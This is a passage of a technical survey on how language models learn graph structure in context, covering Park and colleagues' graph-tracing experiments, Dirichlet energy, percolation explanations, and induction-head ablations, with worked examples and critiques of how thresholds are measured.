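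These cases affect how to read the smooth fits for language models. Bigelow and colleagues say that their model fits average behavior better than it fits the raw data, and *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* fits aggregate scores. Both results are compatible with sharper changes in single prompts.

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities can preserve the steepness of individual jumps. If each prompt follows a logistic curve of width w with its own midpoint, the mean probability curve is wider than any individual curve, but the mean log-odds keeps the individual slope of 1/w. However, a few prompts with probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1 can dominate the mean log-odds.

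Splitting an average into its parts is a useful check even when results for single prompts aren't available. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) does this for average scores that rise and then fall as the training context length grows, and finds the same pattern on separate datasets.

### Sliding windows and two-line fits

Researchers often smooth a curve by averaging over a window of recent tokens. Suppose a measured value jumps from 0 to 1 at token 400 and the window covers the latest 50 tokens. The smoothed value climbs in a straight line from token 400 to token 450, so the jump becomes a ramp with a kink at each end. Averaging over all tokens since the start of the prompt distorts the curve more. After the jump, the average at token N is 1 − 400/N, which reaches one half only at token 800.

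A window can also produce a bend when nothing changes. This matters for class-mean representations, which are averages over a window. Suppose each of a word's vectors equals a fixed value plus independent noise with total variance s². If each average covers k occurrences, the expected squared distance between the averages for two words is

d² + 2s²/k

where d is the true distance. With sixteen equally common words and a window of 50 tokens, k grows to about three while the window fills and then stays there. The measured distance therefore falls until about token 50 and levels off, even though the model represents both words in the same way throughout. Anyone who measures distances this way should start the plot after the window is full, or hold k constant.

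Fitting two connected straight lines can produce a precise but meaningless threshold. Consider the curve 1 − exp(−N/50) again, measured at evenly spaced values of N. The position of the break in the best fit depends on how far the measurements extend:

| Largest N measured | Position of the fitted break |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 40 |
| 200 | about 64 |
| 400 | about 85 |

With accurate data, the confidence interval around each of these breaks would be narrow, but it would only describe uncertainty about the best break's location, assuming that a break exists. For a curve of the form N², the best break always falls exactly in the middle of the range, so doubling the range doubles the supposed threshold, whereas a real kink would stay in the same place. This matters for the graph-tracing experiments, where researchers locate transition points with two-line fits.

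### Checking a reported threshold

Five checks help to decide whether a reported threshold belongs to the model or to the analysis:

1. Plot both the probability and the log-odds, each against N and against log N. If the log-odds form a straight line against N, the change is an ordinary logistic crossover. If they are straight only against log N, the odds grow as a power of N. A jump in the model's probabilities appears in all four plots. For answers of several tokens, plot the loss on each token as well, and compare every measure with its value under guessing.

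2. Look at single prompts, at every context size in the range where the change seems to happen. If researchers line the curves up at their switching points before averaging, they should choose each switching point from different data than they average. Otherwise, lining up the largest step in each noisy curve will create a jump from noise.

3. Compare the broken line with a smooth curve that has equally many free parameters, and judge both on prompts that played no part in the fitting. Leaving out scattered values of N from the same prompt is a weaker test, because neighboring values are so alike. Then repeat the fit over a range twice as long and see whether the break moves.

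4. Vary the size of the task, starting with the length of the answer. If scoring causes the threshold, the all-or-nothing score should follow p^L, or lie somewhat above it when errors cluster. It is not enough to find that the change becomes sharper relative to its location. If each token is right with probability 1 − exp(−N/50), an answer of 10 tokens reaches a score of one half at about 135 examples, and an answer of 100 tokens at about 249. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 150 examples in both cases. Relative to its location, the change has narrowed by more than 40%, although the model learns each token exactly as before. Researchers who want to test for a phase transition should therefore keep the scoring rule and the answer length fixed while they vary the number of words in the task or the width of the network.

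5. Reverse the evidence. After the change, add counterexamples and record when the model switches back. In a separate run, replace the examples with irrelevant text of the same length. If the irrelevant text also triggers the change, the cause is the length of the prompt and not what the examples show. If the model switches back once the counterexamples have brought the log-odds down to zero at the rate at which the examples raised them, accumulated evidence is enough to explain the change. If it switches back much later, the next step is to test for bistability by rearranging a fixed set of examples and counterexamples.

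## The graph-tracing experiments: word representations that follow a graph given in the prompt

The best-known reports of word vectors changing with context come from a graph-tracing task that Park and colleagues designed for *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*. They wanted to know whether a model changes how it represents a familiar word, such as "apple", when the prompt gives the word a role unrelated to fruit. Neuroscientists had already tried a visual version in which volunteers watched images in an order generated by a hidden graph. Brain scans showed that the volunteers had formed a structured representation of the graph.

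### The task

A graph is a set of points, here words, with links between some of them. A small grid could look like this:

```
apple   sand   lamp
bird    math   door
milk    rope   coin
```

Each word in the grid is linked to the words directly beside, above and below it. A random walk starts at one word and repeatedly moves to a randomly chosen neighbor, producing a list such as "apple sand math door math rope coin". The prompt contains only this list, with no description of the grid. After "coin", a model that has inferred the grid's structure should predict "rope" or "door".

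Park and colleagues used three graphs, each with unrelated words in random positions. The first was a 4×4 grid, the second a ring of 10 words, and the third a honeycomb lattice of 30 words, in which no word has more than three neighbors. For the ring, the prompt listed randomly chosen pairs of neighbors instead of a walk, so only the second word of each pair was predictable from the word before it.

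They gave these prompts to Llama-3.1-8B and averaged each word's representations over its occurrences in the latest 50 tokens, mainly using the residual stream after layer 26. A single walk can miss some words, so they ran one prompt from each possible starting word and pooled the vectors.

As the prompts grew longer, the first two principal components came to show the grid or the ring. In the ring experiment, "apple" and "orange" lay close together at layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions on the ring. The grid appeared somewhat distorted, with words in the middle, which a random walk visits more often, lying farther apart than words at the edge.

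### Dirichlet energy and rule-following accuracy

To measure this without relying on pictures, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between the representations of linked words:

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖², summed over all linked pairs i, j

Here hᵢ is the class-mean representation of word i. (The paper's main formula counts every link twice, which only doubles E.) Low energy means neighbors in the graph have similar vectors.

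Take a ring of four words, lamp–goat–coin–river, with river linked back to lamp, and suppose that each vector has only two coordinates:

| | lamp | goat | coin | river | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In ring order | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 |
| Goat and coin swapped | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 4 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 12 |
| Swapped, all coordinates halved | (½, 0) | (−½, 0) | (0, ½) | (0, −½) | 1 + ½ + 1 + ½ = 3 |

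The last row has the lowest energy although its order is wrong, because shrinking all distances lowers the energy of any arrangement. If all words had the same vector, the energy would be zero. Dividing the energy by the sum of the squared distances between all six pairs of words, linked or not, removes the effect of scale. The ratio is 0.5 for the correct order and 0.75 for both swapped versions.

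Rule-following accuracy is the total probability that the model gives, in its output, to the current word's neighbors. Suppose the current word is "lamp" and its neighbors are "goat" and "river". If the model gives "goat" 35%, "river" 25%, "coin" 10%, "lamp" itself 5% and the rest of its vocabulary 25%, the accuracy is 35% + 25% = 60%. The model doesn't have to favor the neighbor that the walk visits next, since nothing in the prompt determines which one that will be.

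### The two curves

On all three graphs, the energy fell as the context grew and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb quickly. Park and colleagues found the same order of events in four other models: Llama-3.2-1B, the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, and the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2. The energy never reached zero, so the vectors had not all become identical. To rule out a fall caused only by the vectors shrinking, the researchers also standardized them. The curves looked similar but noisier, especially for the rings.

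These curves are better evidence than the pictures, because the pictures involved some choice of layer and components, and a ring is easier to find when one can look in many places. The ring plots for the four additional models came from layers 14, 10, 16 and 20, and in Llama-3.2-1B the ring appeared in the second and third components.

Part of the fall in energy could come from the averaging window filling up. For the 4×4 grid, Park and colleagues pooled 16 prompts, so each word's average covers about one occurrence at the first token and about 50 once the window is full. That increase would remove 98% of any random noise in the measured distances. The filling window could explain a fall within the first 50 tokens, but not one that continues after that.

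Accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. To see whether simple copying could explain this, Park and colleagues calculated how well a model would do if it always succeeded when the current word had appeared before and always failed otherwise. If every word in the prompt were an independent draw from n words, the chance that a given word had appeared among l earlier ones would be

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

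If words are drawn uniformly at random from a set of 50, the chance that a given word has already appeared is 64% after 50 tokens and 87% after 100. The chance that it has appeared at least twice is 26% after 50 tokens and 60% after 100. Neither probability matched Llama's accuracy on a ring of 50 words or a grid of 25.

This comparison rules out two particular copying rules, but it is weak evidence against copying in general. On honeycombs of 48 to 286 words, Llama's accuracy was generally lower than both copying curves, so it could have been copying imperfectly. The formula also assumes independent draws, but a random walk often steps straight back to a word it has just left, so repeats come earlier than the formula predicts. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, which reuses the task on 3×3 and 4×4 grids, counts the repeats in the actual walks instead.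 It treats the result as showing when copying becomes possible, not as a limit on what a model could learn about the graph.

### Why low energy produces a picture of the graph

Nothing in the definition of energy mentions principal components, but there is a mathematical connection. Go back to the four-word ring and give each word a single number, with the squares of the four numbers adding up to 1. Some patterns of numbers have lower energy than others:

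| Pattern | lamp | goat | coin | river | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 4 |

Each pattern has the lowest energy possible for a pattern at right angles to those above it. Pattern 1 gives every word the same number, so it carries no information about the graph. If we use pattern 2 as the horizontal coordinate and pattern 3 as the vertical one, lamp is on the right, goat at the top, coin on the left and river at the bottom, so the words form the ring. Mathematicians call this a spectral embedding. It works for many graphs because low-energy patterns change gradually from neighbor to neighbor, as a coordinate on a map does.

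A set of word vectors is a combination of such patterns, each along its own direction in the model's space. The set's total energy is the sum of each pattern's energy multiplied by its squared size. Suppose the vectors must have some minimum spread in each of several directions, and the minimums differ. The lowest-energy solution gives the largest size to pattern 1, the next largest to pattern 2, and so on. PCA first subtracts the average vector, which removes pattern 1. The first two principal components are then patterns 2 and 3, so the plot shows the graph. Park and colleagues prove this for any graph.

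They then checked how closely Llama's principal components matched the spectral embedding, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match:

| Graph | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.950 | 0.954 |
| Ring | 0.942 | 0.930 |
| Honeycomb | 0.745 | 0.755 |

Two random patterns over 30 words typically have a similarity of about 0.2, so even the honeycomb result is far from chance. Squaring the similarity gives the share of a component that the predicted pattern accounts for, which is about 90% for the grid but only 56% for the honeycomb. On the ring and the square grid, patterns 2 and 3 have equal energy, so rotating the pair gives an equally good embedding. The similarities for these graphs therefore depend on which rotation the researchers compare with.

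The proof applies to vectors that minimize the energy subject to these conditions, but it doesn't show that a language model's representations do this. Park and colleagues hypothesize that they do, in which case the energy should keep decreasing as the context grows. The similarities they report fit the hypothesis, but any process that gives neighboring words similar vectors would tend to produce the same kind of picture.

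### Days of the week in a new order

A model can easily rearrange its representations of unrelated words, but weekdays are harder because it already represents them as a ring in calendar order. Park and colleagues made a new ring in which no two neighboring days are consecutive in the week, and filled the prompt with pairs of neighbors from that ring.

At layer 21, the first two principal components still showed the calendar ring. The new links formed a star when drawn on this ring, because each one crossed the middle. The third and fourth components showed the new ring.

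The energy needs to be measured separately for these components. On a circle of radius 1, the squared distance is 0.75 between consecutive days and 2.4 between days two steps apart. As long as the calendar ring fills the first two components, their energy for the new graph is high, whatever happens in the other components. When Park and colleagues computed the energy separately for each pair of components, they found that it fell in the third and fourth.

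At first, the model gave much of its probability to the current day's neighbors in the calendar. This probability dropped quickly once the prompt contradicted the calendar order, then fell slowly as the probability of the day's neighbors in the new ring rose. Eventually, the model predicted the new ring well.

This case also shows a limit of the energy argument. If the model had minimized the energy of the new graph without constraint, the new ring would have replaced the old arrangement in the first two components. Training had apparently already fixed much of the spread, and the context added a second arrangement without removing the first.

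### Other models and stricter measures

Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiment with three sizes of Gemma 3 and with OLMo-2-13B, an open model from another developer. Their graphs were grids and straight lines of 16 or 25 words. They divided the energy by the sum of squared distances between all pairs of words, as in the four-word example. They also measured the correlation between distances in the model and distances in the graph, which includes words that are far apart as well as neighbors.

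Overall, the vectors again came to match the graph as the context grew, but less regularly than the original results suggest. On a 16-word line, OLMo's vectors matched the graph early in the prompt but no longer matched it much later. For grids, the match was best at between 100 and 1,550 tokens, depending on the model, grid size and prompt format. When the walk was part of the model's own reply, the smallest Gemma reached its best match at 300 tokens for the 16-word grid and at 100 for the 25-word grid, although the larger grid should take longer to learn. This suggests that the point of best match is too unstable to serve as a threshold. OLMo's loss of the match also contradicts the idea that the energy always falls as the context grows.

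In a second replication, the graph became visible without any fall in energy. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B walks on a ring of 16 words and divided the energy by the overall spread of the vectors. On this scale, a random arrangement would score about 1.07 and the best possible one 0.08. The energy was 0.785 in short contexts and 0.828 ± 0.076 after 1,400 tokens. Over the same range, the ring went from partly to clearly visible in the first two components. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the geometry and the predictions "move together", but their energy figures don't support this. The ring probably appeared without a fall in energy because it dominated two components while much of the spread lay in others, where neighbors were no closer than other words.

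*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended these experiments to links that the prompt had never shown. It used a 4×4 grid in which each position stood for four words, such as four animals. The prompt followed a walk between positions, showing one randomly chosen word for each position visited. The researchers kept certain pairs of words from appearing in sequence, although their positions were neighbors. When one of these pairs later appeared, Gemma-2-27B still favored the right words, but less strongly than for pairs already shown. Copying exact word pairs can't explain this. However, the four words at each position were similar in meaning, so the model may have generalized from one animal to another without representing a grid.

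### A jump, a kink or a crossover

Park and colleagues describe their results in three ways. In the caption of their main plot, they write that the model "continuously develops" its representation of the task. In the text, they report that the slope of the accuracy curve changes suddenly, and they compare this to a second-order phase transition, also called a continuous phase transition. In the appendix, they describe an "abrupt, discontinuous change" in performance in the captions for graphs of different sizes.

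The second description fits the evidence best. Park and colleagues locate the transition point by fitting connected straight lines to accuracy, which rises slowly and then faster, forming a kink. Nothing in the results suggests that accuracy jumps between neighboring context sizes, so "discontinuous" is wrong in the strict sense.

It is harder to tell whether there is a true kink, because part of the rise in rule-following accuracy could come from learning the vocabulary. A model that knew only which 16 words were in use, and gave each the same probability, would already reach about 20% on the 4×4 grid, because the words on a walk have a little over three neighbors on average. The metric itself wouldn't create a false kink, since it is a probability and the answer is a single word.

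Hosseini and colleagues used a measure that largely avoids this problem. They compared the scores of neighbors and non-neighbors before the softmax turns them into probabilities, so an equal increase for every word in the graph cancels out. On a 6×6 grid, the gap widened as the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens. They measured it at five context sizes, which is enough to show that the change is spread over a wide range but too few to rule out a kink within it.

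A bigger concern is that a logarithmic axis can make a smooth curve look as if it had a threshold. Park and colleagues describe the slope as "log-linear", which means that it measures how much accuracy rises each time the context doubles. Their copying formula, which for 50 words is almost exactly 1 − exp(−N/50), would seem to have a threshold on a logarithmic axis. Llama's accuracy didn't follow that formula, but many other smooth curves bend in the same way.

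Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to accuracy on the same task:

p(N) = p₀ + (q − p₀) / (1 + exp(−(b + γN^(1−α))))

Accuracy starts at p₀ and approaches q. The constant b is the initial log-odds of following the graph, γ is the strength of the evidence from the context, and α makes later tokens count for less. The curve is a crossover with no kink. The researchers compared different versions of this curve with one another but not with a broken line, so the results fit either a kink or a crossover steep enough to resemble one. Averaging over prompts makes it even harder to tell the two apart.

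### Changing the graph partway through

Park and colleagues kept the graph fixed throughout each prompt. Changing it partway through tests whether the model's representations can also stop following a graph. 堀場 and 矢向 (Horiba and Yakoh, 2026) ran this test on Llama-3.2-1B in *文脈内構造切替下での大規模言語モデルにおける文脈内表現学習の幾何学的解析*, a Japanese conference paper that was not peer reviewed. Their prompts ran to 3,000 tokens, and the graph changed after 1,000 tokens and changed back after 2,000.

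In one version, the new graph used the same words but shared no links with the old one. The model's predictions began to follow the new graph, and accuracy on the old one fell sharply. When the old graph returned, accuracy on it recovered within a relatively short stretch of text, so the switch was not permanent. One would also need the switching points in individual prompts to distinguish simple accumulation of evidence from bistability.

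The energy fell and stayed low for both graphs, even while the model's predictions followed only one, so low energy alone doesn't show which graph the model is using. Horiba and Yakoh suggest that the word vectors had settled into an arrangement that suited both graphs. A simpler possibility is that all the vectors had moved closer together. That would have lowered both energies, because Horiba and Yakoh divided the energy by the number of links and the number of coordinates, and neither corrects for overall scale.

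In the other version, the new graph came with new words, and the energy of the old graph barely changed while the prompt followed the new one. This result is less informative than it looks, because later tokens can't affect the vectors at earlier positions in a model of this kind. The old words' vectors therefore couldn't change until those words appeared again.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues mixed two graphs more finely, building prompts from 100-token segments that each came from either a grid or a ring over the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal shares of both, after 1,400 tokens, some principal components showed the grid and others showed the ring. The informative result is that the graphs appeared in separate components, much as the two orders of the week did. Kowalyshyn and colleagues emphasize that the two graphs occupied directions at right angles to each other, but principal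 components are always at right angles. They argue that a circuit that only copied local transitions would have blended the two graphs into one arrangement.

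## What sets the amount of context needed in graph tracing

In their graph-tracing experiments, Park and colleagues found that a model needs a longer prompt to follow a larger graph. They suggest that accuracy may rise sharply once the links in the prompt connect most of the words. Simply copying earlier word pairs could also explain why larger graphs need more context.

### The power law in graph size

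Park and colleagues traced grids of different sizes with Llama-3.1-8B. They fitted each accuracy curve with two straight lines on a logarithmic axis, one for the slow early phase and one for the faster phase after it. The lines meet at the transition point.

The transition point came later on larger grids, and Park and colleagues report that it follows a power law:

N_c = A·nᵃ

n is the number of words, and A and a are constants. The text of the paper doesn't give the exponent a. The grids labeled in their plot have 25, 36, 64 and 144 words. They also report a power law for honeycombs, but for rings they show only the accuracy curves.

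The exponent is harder to interpret because the caption describes the graph as an m × m grid but also calls m the number of nodes. Such a grid has m² nodes, so a transition point proportional to the number of words would have an exponent of 1 if m is the number of nodes, but 2 if m is the grid's side length. The honeycomb caption repeats this wording, including the m × m grid.

The range from 25 to 144 words spans less than a factor of six, and many other formulas look like power laws over such a short range. For example, a power law with an exponent of 1.25 that matches n·log n at 25 and 144 words differs from it by less than 3% at 36 and 64 words. Measured transition points are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish the two.

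The power law also doesn't show that the accuracy curve has a real kink. Suppose accuracy depends only on N/n, the number of tokens per word. Doubling the number of words then stretches the curve by a factor of two, so the fitted break doubles too, even if the curve is smooth. This holds if the range of measurements also doubles; with a fixed range, the break can drift. So the power law is evidence about how quickly the model learns graphs of different sizes, but only weak evidence about whether the learning is abrupt.

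### How much context copying needs

Park and colleagues' copying baseline behaves this way. It is the chance that the current word has appeared among l earlier tokens, 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l, where n is the number of words. For 25 words, the chance that none of 17 tokens is the current word is 0.96^17, or just under 50%, so the baseline reaches one half at 17 tokens. The stricter version, which requires two earlier appearances, reaches one half at 42. For 144 words, the figures are 100 and 242 tokens. Both thresholds grow almost in proportion to n, so perfect copying would itself produce a power law with an exponent close to 1.

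Llama needs far more context than the one-appearance formula predicts. For 16 words, the formula gives 90% accuracy at 36 tokens. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* repeats the experiment on a 4×4 grid, where Llama-3.1-8B took about 1,000 tokens to reach roughly that accuracy.

This gap rules out perfect copying, but the baseline leaves out at least three other kinds. The most important is gradual copying. The baseline goes from complete failure to complete success at the first or second appearance of a word, and the one in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* is just as all-or-nothing. A real model also has expectations from training about what follows "apple", and a single example may not outweigh them. Suppose each earlier appearance counts as one vote for a valid next word, against c fixed votes for everything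 else. After N tokens, each word has appeared about N/n times, so

accuracy ≈ N / (N + cn)

With c = 7 and 16 words, the formula gives 50% accuracy at 112 tokens and 90% at 1,008. Because c was fitted to the figure of about 1,000 tokens, matching that figure is not evidence for the formula. On a logarithmic axis, the curve rises slowly and then quickly, as Llama's does, but it has no kink. Its midpoint is proportional to n, and it lies below the one-appearance curve at every length. Park and colleagues' results therefore don't rule out this kind of copying.

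A model could also score well by copying the word before the current one. In a random walk, that word is always a neighbor of the current one, so a model that always predicted it would score 100% from the second token onward. Llama clearly doesn't do this at the start, when its accuracy is low, but the baseline can't show how much of the later rise comes from such copying.

The ring prompts need a different baseline because they consist of random pairs of neighbors, and each pair is unrelated to the next. An earlier appearance of a word is therefore useful for copying only if the word came first in its pair, which happens about half the time. For the ring of 50 words, this raises the halfway point from 35 tokens to about 70.

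### The percolation hypothesis

Park and colleagues propose a different explanation, based on bond percolation, in which links are added at random to a set of unconnected points. At first the points form many small clusters. Past a critical share of links, called the percolation threshold, one cluster suddenly begins to include a sizable part of all the points. In a very large system, this transition is continuous.

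On a very large square grid, the threshold is one half. One way to see why is to draw a line through the gap left by each missing link. These lines are links in a second square grid, and when half of the original links are missing, both grids have half of their links.

The Dirichlet energy provides the connection with language models. In the earlier ring lamp–goat–coin–river, suppose the prompt has included only the links lamp–goat and coin–river. Assigning 0.5 to lamp and goat and −0.5 to coin and river gives zero energy, because each word has the same number as the only neighbor seen so far. If the model's vectors minimize the energy of the links seen so far, the first principal component will separate the two clusters and show nothing else about the ring. Park and colleagues conclude that a picture of the graph can appear only once the model has found a large connected component, and they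 suggest that the bend in the accuracy curves marks the same event.

They call the analogy "still loose". Their graphs are small enough for finite-size rounding to be significant, and they say that testing any scaling law from percolation theory would require graphs that differ in size by at least a factor of 100.

The energy argument also has a gap, because it predicts when the picture appears, whereas the power law describes when the accuracy curve bends. Percolation doesn't fully explain the picture either. Lepori and colleagues found that for some combinations of model and graph, the vectors match the graph early in the prompt and less well later, although the number of links shown can only increase.

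### Counting the links that a prompt reveals

Park and colleagues did not check whether their prompts could produce a percolation transition at all. Counting links provides such a check, and the results fit the hypothesis poorly.

The grid prompts are random walks, so each step starts from the word where the last one ended. The links seen so far therefore always form one connected piece. It grows one word at a time, and there are no separate clusters to merge.

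The ring prompts do produce separate clusters, because each pair can come from anywhere on the ring. But a ring has no percolation threshold below full coverage. If a random 90% of the links are present, a word has on average nine unbroken links on each side before the first gap. A typical word therefore belongs to a cluster of about 19 words, however large the ring is, which is about 2% of a 1,000-word ring. One cluster can include a large share of the ring only when almost no links are missing.

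Connecting a whole ring still takes a definite amount of context. A ring of ten words is connected once the prompt has shown nine of its ten links, since one gap leaves an unbroken chain. The first pair always shows a new link, the next does so with probability 9/10, and so on. The average number of pairs needed is

10/10 + 10/9 + 10/8 + … + 10/2 ≈ 19.3

or about 39 tokens. For the ring of 50 words, it is 175 pairs, or 350 tokens. If connection is what matters, the bend for that ring should come near 350 tokens. Park and colleagues mark the transition point in a plot but don't state it in the text.

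Kowalyshyn and colleagues do give a rough figure, for walks on a ring of 16 words. Their smooth curve has its midpoint near 200 tokens. The relevant counts are:

| Event on a 16-word ring | Tokens |
|---|---|
| The copying formula reaches one half | 11 |
| The walk has visited every word (average) | about 120 |
| Midpoint of the fitted accuracy curve | about 200 |

By a standard result, a walk that has covered a stretch of k words takes k steps on average to reach a new one, so the second figure is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 15, which is 120. The midpoint is in the same range, but this isn't much support for percolation. The visited words were connected throughout, and the last two figures don't measure comparable events, since the midpoint of a smooth curve comes later than the bend where its rise begins.

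Counting links predicts the amount of context needed even less accurately on a 4×4 grid. If the grid's 24 links arrived in random order, half of them would have appeared after about 16 draws, but Llama's accuracy is still rising hundreds of tokens later.

A supporter of the hypothesis could reply that the transition depends on which links the model has learned, and that the model learns a link only after seeing it several times. The learned links could then form separate clusters even in a walk. This version is harder to refute but predicts less. If the model must see a link eight times to learn it, it will have learned half of the links in a grid after roughly eight tokens per link. The number of links is nearly proportional to the number of words, so the transition point would again grow nearly in proportion to n, as it does with gradual copying, and measuring the exponent would not distinguish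 the two explanations.

### Where percolation predicts a shift better

Percolation has worked better for changes over training. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each thing can have only certain properties. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The things and properties were divided into ten classes, and each thing could have any property in its class. The training text showed only some of the valid combinations, so the models had to infer the rest.

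In this setting, the task requires information from clusters of linked things and properties. If the text has shown that men walk, lawyers walk and men are tall, these combinations link "lawyer" to "tall", and the model can infer that a lawyer may be tall. When E things and K properties are connected at random, a large cluster forms after about √(E·K) different combinations. For one class in the main experiment, with 90 things and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs.

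The theory predicts how the transition shifts with the number of properties, K, but not the training step at which it occurs. With E fixed, the number of training steps needed should grow as the square root of K, so four times as many properties should take twice as many steps. When Lubana and colleagues divided the training steps by √K, the transitions for different values of K lined up on two measures of whether the model respected the valid combinations. On a third task, unscrambling sentences, the transitions lined up only when they divided by K^1.5, which would mean that four times as many properties take eight times as many steps. They do not explain this exponent.

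The success doesn't carry over to graph tracing, because two words in the same cluster there aren't necessarily neighbors. Opposite corners of a grid are in the same cluster, but neither is a valid next word after the other. So a large cluster in a grid doesn't directly add correct answers the way it does in the artificial language.

### The number of links as a measure of complexity

Kowalyshyn and colleagues suggest that the amount of context needed depends on the length of the graph's description. They count four bits per link, enough to name one of 16 words, which gives 96 bits for the 4×4 grid and 64 for the ring. In their model, a longer description lowers the initial log-odds of following the graph, so the grid should need more context. They report that Llama did learn the ring faster. This order is hard to explain by percolation, since a ring needs nearly all of its links to form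 a large cluster and a grid needs only about half.

However, the result doesn't show that description length is the cause. The model has two adjustable numbers for the initial log-odds, a baseline and a penalty per bit, and the experiment has only two graphs, so any difference in favor of the ring will produce a positive penalty. Copying could also favor the ring, because words repeat sooner there. A random walk steps straight back half the time on a ring but only a third of the time on a 4×4 grid.

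Kowalyshyn and colleagues also mixed segments from the two graphs, and the midpoint for the grid came later as the share of ring segments rose. A copying model would also need a longer prompt, because if half of the prompt comes from the ring, 1,000 tokens contain only 500 about the grid. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying can't explain the delay, but their formula includes this dilution, since it multiplies the context size by each graph's share.

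### Which graph sizes would decide the matter

Park and colleagues recommend a hundredfold range, which could mean grids from 25 to about 2,500 words. If the context needed stays at the 12 or 13 tokens per word implied by the 16-word ring, the largest grid would take about 31,000 tokens to reach its midpoint.

The steepness of the accuracy curves would distinguish percolation from gradual copying better than the exponent does. If a percolation transition drives accuracy, finite-size scaling requires that as the graph grows, the rise should span a narrower range of context lengths relative to the length at which it occurs. With gradual copying, the context has to grow by a factor of 81 for accuracy to go from 10% to 90%, whatever the number of words. Park and colleagues describe the two-phase shape as very robust across graph sizes but don't report whether it sharpens as the graph grows.

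Walks on rings could distinguish the explanations with a smaller range of graph sizes. After 400 steps, a random walk has typically visited about 32 words, whether the ring has 100 words or 1,000. A model that copies would see about as much repetition on either ring, so its accuracy should be similar. A model that had to see the whole ring before it could predict well would need an average of 4,950 steps for 100 words and almost 500,000 for 1,000.

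Researchers could test the effect of connection itself without large graphs. They could list random pairs from two separate grids and, in some prompts, add a single link between the grids. Accuracy should change across both grids if joining the clusters matters, but only for the two words at the ends of the new link if the model is copying.

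## Why the graph geometry appears, and whether the model uses it

In graph tracing, a model's word vectors take on the layout of the graph behind the prompt shortly before its predictions start improving quickly. Park and colleagues inferred that this reorganization "allows the model to perform well" on the task. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (ICLR blogpost track, 2026) proposes instead that the model solves the task by copying, and that the layout is a side effect of the attention heads that copying needs. Copying is enough in principle, because any word that followed the current one earlier in a random walk is a valid next word.

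### Switching off the heads

The post tests this in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. To find the relevant ones, the researchers gave the model 32 random tokens and then the same 32 again. They ranked the heads by how much attention each paid to the token 31 positions back in the second copy, where an induction head looks, and to the preceding token, where a previous-token head looks. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero and ran the model on 1,400-token walks on a 4×4 grid:

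| Heads switched off | Rule-following accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads of other kinds | about 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

Accuracy still rose as the context grew when the induction heads were removed, but it leveled off when the previous-token heads were removed. A plausible reason is that every induction head depends on the previous-token heads' output, so removing a few previous-token heads disables many induction heads.

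Turning off the top 32 previous-token heads removed the grid from the principal components at layer 26, but turning off the top 32 induction heads did not.

A model can have a clear grid in its vectors and still predict poorly, so the grid alone doesn't produce good predictions. The model may still use the grid, though. If induction heads are the components that use it, removing them would also lower accuracy and leave the grid in place. Removing the previous-token heads damages both the grid and accuracy, which could happen whether or not the model uses the grid.

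The conference abstract of *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* overstates the evidence in claiming that induction circuits can "fully" explain task performance. Guessing evenly among the 16 words would score about 0.20, and the model scored twice that without its top 32 induction heads. Weaker induction heads may account for the remaining performance, but so might another mechanism. The abstract makes a weaker claim about the geometry, that it "may be a byproduct".

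### One mixing step on a ring

In a random walk, each word follows one of its neighbors, so previous-token heads always copy information from a neighbor into the word's vector. Averaged over many occurrences, each word's vector therefore becomes its own vector plus something like the mean of its neighbors' vectors. The post tries this on 16 random vectors with 4,096 coordinates each. Their principal components show no structure at first, but they show a clear grid after each vector is mixed once with its neighbors' vectors.

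A ring of ten words shows why this works. Give each word i a random vector eᵢ of length 1, and mix once:

ẽᵢ = eᵢ + ½(eᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ₊₁)

Random vectors with thousands of coordinates are almost at right angles to one another, so all pairs start out about equally far apart. Mixing changes that:

| Position on the ring | Squared distance before | Squared distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 2 | 1 |
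| Two steps apart | 2 | 2.5 |
| Three or more steps apart | 2 | 3 |

Neighbors move closer because each now contains half of the other's original vector. The ring's Dirichlet energy falls from 20 to 10, or from 0.22 to 0.09 when divided by the sum over all pairs of words.

To see what principal component analysis makes of this, write the ten vectors as a sum of waves around the ring. A wave with k cycles gives word i the number cos(2πki/10), or the same with a sine. The mean of the numbers on either side of word i is cos(2πk/10) times its own number, so mixing multiplies the whole wave by 1 + cos(2πk/10):

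| Cycles around the ring (k) | Multiplied by | Share of the spread before | Share of the spread after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 22% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.31 | 22% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.69 | 22% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 22% | 1% |
| 5 | 0 | 11% | 0% |

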